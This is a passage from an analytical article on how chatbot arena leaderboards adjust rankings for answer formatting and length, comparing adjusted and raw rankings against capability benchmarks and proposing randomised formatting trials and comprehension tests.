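of the battles. The adjusted ranking assumes that $s$ is 0, and the raw ranking assumes that it is 1. With $s = 0.5$, A would deserve a win rate of 53%, and both rankings would be wrong by three points.

The value of $s$ could fall outside that range. It would be above 1 if formatting helped people more than they realised when they voted, and negative if formatting made answers worse, for example by hiding a missing step. Researchers would need to measure something besides votes to estimate it.

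### When formatting has no effect at all

Style control can also give wrong results when voters ignore formatting. Suppose Models C and D each write a rich answer half the time and a thin one the other half, and a rich answer beats a thin one 70% of the time. The models are equally good, so each wins 50% of their battles. But C formats every answer, while D formats only its rich ones.

When both answers are formatted, D's answer is always rich and C's is rich half the time, so C wins 40% of these battles (the average of 50% and 30%). When only C's answer is formatted, D's is always thin, and C wins 60%.

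A regression on these battles gives C a rating 70 points below D's, because C loses more often when formatting is equal. It also estimates that formatting adds 0.81 to the log-odds of winning, although formatting does not influence any voter.

This mistake happens because formatting reveals something about D's content but nothing about C's. A real leaderboard compares many models with different habits, so the error would usually be smaller. Still, style control could unfairly penalise a model that formats everything if its rivals mostly format when they have more to say. An experiment that changed only the formatting would expose the error, because the votes would not change.

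### What the arenas claim

Li and colleagues expect style control to make scores "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". Arena later described its tone analysis as isolating "intrinsic quality from stylistic embellishments". Both descriptions are accurate only if style isn't part of a model's quality, but Li and colleagues admit that what counts as a confounder depends partly on interpretation.

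Scale AI similarly wants its SEAL Showdown rankings to "reflect underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation", but it introduces the leaderboard as a measure of human preferences in natural chat. These are different goals. Showdown users preferred formatted answers, so a ranking that removes this preference no longer measures what they preferred. The adjusted ranking doesn't measure capability directly either, because it is still based on votes. Scale AI warns that its regression may leave out other confounders.

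According to Zilinskas and colleagues, Compar:IA's website makes the narrower claim that style control removes the influence of length and formatting. The researchers interpret the adjusted score as the preference that remains after accounting for the presentation features they measured, and warn against reading it as "pure skill". Their interpretation is the most defensible of these descriptions because it doesn't depend on whether the removed influence was good or bad.

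Surge AI thinks style control does too little, because the votes themselves are careless. Zilinskas and colleagues worry that it may do too much, particularly when it controls for length, since a longer answer can be more complete. They consider such a control a defensible choice about what to measure, but not a way to recover a "uniquely correct ranking".

### What Compar:IA's votes can tell us

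Zilinskas and colleagues ran three descriptive tests to see whether their data favoured either explanation. They first compared each model's average use of bold, lists and headers with its score. The correlation was 0.60 with raw scores and 0.46 after style control.

The positive correlation could arise because formatting wins undeserved votes or because good models format more. The remaining correlation of 0.46 shows that models that formatted heavily still tended to win after the regression accounted for formatting. Their content may have been better, or they may have had other attractive features that the regression didn't include.

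Next, the researchers split the battles by the models' raw scores and estimated the effects of formatting separately in each group. The table shows how much a lead of one standard deviation changes the odds of winning.

| Models | Battles | Headers | Lists | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated | 32,439 | +10.5% | +13.8% | +20.3% |
| Middle | 13,691 | +1.0% | +8.8% | +12.2% |
| Highest-rated | 15,928 | +13.7% | −5.4% | +13.5% |

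Bold text was most strongly associated with winning among the weakest models. We would expect this if formatting hid flaws in poor answers. But weak models may also write less clearly, in which case bold text would help their readers more. Headers don't follow the same pattern, and the tiers that group models by strength are based on votes that formatting may already have influenced.

The third test, a −0.98 correlation between a model's average formatting and its change in score, only confirms that the regression adjusted scores for formatting as intended.

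The researchers also looked at the 7,273 battles between models whose order changed under formatting control. The winner had more bold, lists and headers in 51.6% of these battles, and the loser had more in 40.9%. Again, this is hard to interpret, because the regression reversed these pairs based on their formatting, so we would expect formatting to be associated with winning.

Knowing why people voted might help show whether style control removes bias or quality. The data release has no message-level reactions, so the researchers couldn't check whether voters cited "clear formatting" as a reason. Such reasons would show that voters noticed and liked the formatting, but not that it helped them.

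### The comparison with capability benchmarks

One possible way to choose between the rankings is to compare them with an outside measure of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

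| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
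| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with every benchmark, but only slightly in most cases. The 95% confidence interval for the change on the Epoch index runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The other six intervals also include zero, although the upper bound for FrontierMath is exactly zero.

The seven falls out of seven are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and the researchers compared each one with the same arena rankings. Seven independent coin tosses would all land the same way about 1.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to comparisons that overlap this much.

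The ranking with full control, which also adjusts for length and language, had a lower correlation than the raw ranking with six benchmarks and a higher one with Aider Polyglot. All of these differences could be due to chance too.

Zilinskas and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared Compar:IA with LMArena. Formatting control raised the correlation with all four LMArena rankings they tested, by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals for these increases also include zero. LMArena is also based on human votes and isn't an independent measure of capability, so even a clear increase would only have shown that two groups of voters agreed more closely.

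The benchmark comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium (2508), the two models that changed most on the live leaderboard, because neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank above Mistral Medium, which makes the adjusted ranking look more plausible. Zilinskas and colleagues call this "face-validity evidence" and warn that it depends on what people already believed.

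Style control doesn't always make a ranking look more plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.9 on the Epoch index and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 140.3. Yet on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, Flash was 10 places above Pro in the raw ranking and 15 places above it with style control.

Even a larger benchmark study couldn't settle whether formatting helps readers, because benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath check only whether an answer is correct. Two models that solve the same problems get equal scores even if one explains its solutions more clearly. Style control might therefore improve the correlation between arena scores and the benchmark by removing a real advantage in clarity.

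If the most capable models also used the most formatting, removing its effect would instead lower the correlation, even if the formatting were useless. We can use the benchmarks to check whether models that format heavily also tend to be good at science or programming, but not whether their formatting is useful.

### Whether style control discourages over-formatting

In April 2025, Willison wrote that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on arena scores. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to add formatting if it raises those scores, even when it doesn't improve the answers.

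Style control should weaken this incentive. If Model B in the earlier example started formatting 80% of its answers instead of 20%, it would catch up with Model A in the raw ranking, but its adjusted score wouldn't change because the regression would attribute the extra wins to formatting.

The 2024 version of style control counts only length, headers, list items and bold text. A developer could make a model use more tables or emoji instead. If voters liked them, the model would gain points except where they coincided with the counted features. Arena has since added emoji and tone, which closes part of this gap, but any fixed list leaves out some features.

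The relative difference also fails to distinguish ten headers from one when the opposing answer has none, so any votes a model gained from the extra nine would raise its adjusted score. A regression that used the plain difference in counts, as Scale AI's does, would take the extra headers into account.

Developers can also format selectively. On Compar:IA, a typical lead in bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning on advice prompts but only 19.0% overall (0.33 and 0.17 in log-odds). If both estimates were accurate, a model that added bold text only to advice would keep roughly half of the gain after style control. Whether this would be a good incentive depends on whether bold text makes advice easier to follow or just makes it look authoritative.

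Style control can also discourage useful formatting. If a developer adds helpful headers to the answers of a model that used none, voters may be happier, but the model's adjusted score may not improve. The correction affects only the published score, so developers who train reward models on the raw votes will still teach them to favour formatting.

Arenas may therefore need rules as well as statistics. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's response to the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles, added the publicly available version of the model, and updated its policies. It had introduced style control eight months earlier, but the public can't learn from a regression that the model on the leaderboard differs from the one they can download.

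### Publishing more than one ranking

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw ranking beside the adjusted one and explaining what the adjustment removes. Readers can then see how much a model's position depends on its presentation. For a reader with no preference between the two definitions of quality, a model that places fourth in both rankings is a safer choice than one that moves from 47th to first.

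They also recommend choosing the adjusted versions in advance. Otherwise, an arena could try several sets of features and publish whichever produces the most believable top ten. Outsiders can check for this if they have the data and code. LMArena's Arena-Rank package includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, which researchers can adapt to other features.

Publishing rankings both with and without style control takes little extra work, and Arena already does it for text. But readers can't tell from the two rankings whether voters had good reason to prefer a model's formatting.

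### Randomising or normalising the layout

An arena could test whether formatting causes wins by running a randomized experiment. In each battle of the experiment, it would choose at random whether to show one formatted answer with or without its formatting, and leave the opponent's answer unchanged. Any consistent difference in win rate between the formatted and unformatted versions would then come from the formatting.

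An arena would need about 4,900 battles for this to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 54%. Compar:IA collected 137,293 decisive French votes in less than two years, so at its average rate it could collect that many in about a month. Detecting a one-point change as reliably would take about 78,000 battles.

The main difficulty, as in the same-content tests, is that a language model asked to turn a list into prose may change more than the layout.

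Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of side effect in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. They asked three models to answer in one of 12 styles, such as "concise" or "friendly", and had an AI judge compare these answers with neutral ones. The judge rated the concise answer as more expert than the neutral one only 25.6% of the time.

Asking for both qualities didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3, it raised the win rate for expertise from 28.1% to 70.9% but lowered the win rate for conciseness from 81.2% to 48.2%. Cho and colleagues didn't test Markdown, and an AI judge's idea of expertise may differ from a person's. Still, their results are a good reason to have people check rewritten answers before using them in an experiment.

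An arena could show every answer in the same plain style instead of randomising the layout. Voters then couldn't reward bold text, and the arena wouldn't have to estimate its effect. This would avoid the mistake in the example of Models C and D, where the regression did not separate formatting from richer content.

But plain text would unfairly penalise a model that used a table to compare six products. Voters would also judge answers in a form that few chatbot users see. In the example of Models A and B, normalising the layout would produce a tie whether or not the formatting was useful, because normalisation, like style control, is based on the assumption that formatting deserves no credit.

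### Measuring comprehension along with the vote

To find out how much credit formatting deserves, researchers would have to test readers as well as ask for their votes. They could test people on the same answer in different layouts, then ask which version they preferred. The table shows how to interpret some possible results.

| Effect on votes | Effect on reading | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
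| Formatting wins more | People read better | At least part of the advantage is merit |
| Formatting wins more | No change | The advantage is probably bias, unless people benefit in another way |
| No change | People read better | Votes miss a real benefit |
| Formatting wins more | People read worse | Even the adjusted ranking is too generous to formatting |

The experiment would be harder to run on a public arena, where users ask their own questions and nobody has prepared a test for each one. Researchers could instead recruit people to work through a fixed set of questions. This would reveal less about ordinary use but much more about whether the formatting helped.

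They would also need to decide how much a gain in comprehension is worth. Arena has already made a similar choice about accuracy. In July 2026, it launched a factuality leaderboard based on votes and more than 2 million labelled claims from about 170,000 battles. Factuality has a default weight of 25%, but users have to select the adjustment under "Corrections", according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

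An arena could combine votes with comprehension scores in the same way. People would disagree about the right weight, but the score would at least include evidence that readers benefited, which style control currently lacks.

### The trials Arena announced

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, it planned to run randomised trials on the effects of length, Markdown and other features. Arena doesn't appear to have published one. Its copy of the announcement still listed the trials as future work in October 2026, and its 2025 tone analysis was also observational.

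Between November 2025 and October 2026, Arena listed no research articles about randomising layout and recorded no trial of it in its leaderboard changelog. Arena may have run one privately, since companies often test website changes without publishing the results.

Arena has the means to run a randomized formatting trial. In March 2026, it began an experiment that turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena could use some of those battles for the trial, randomly choosing whether voters see an answer's formatting.
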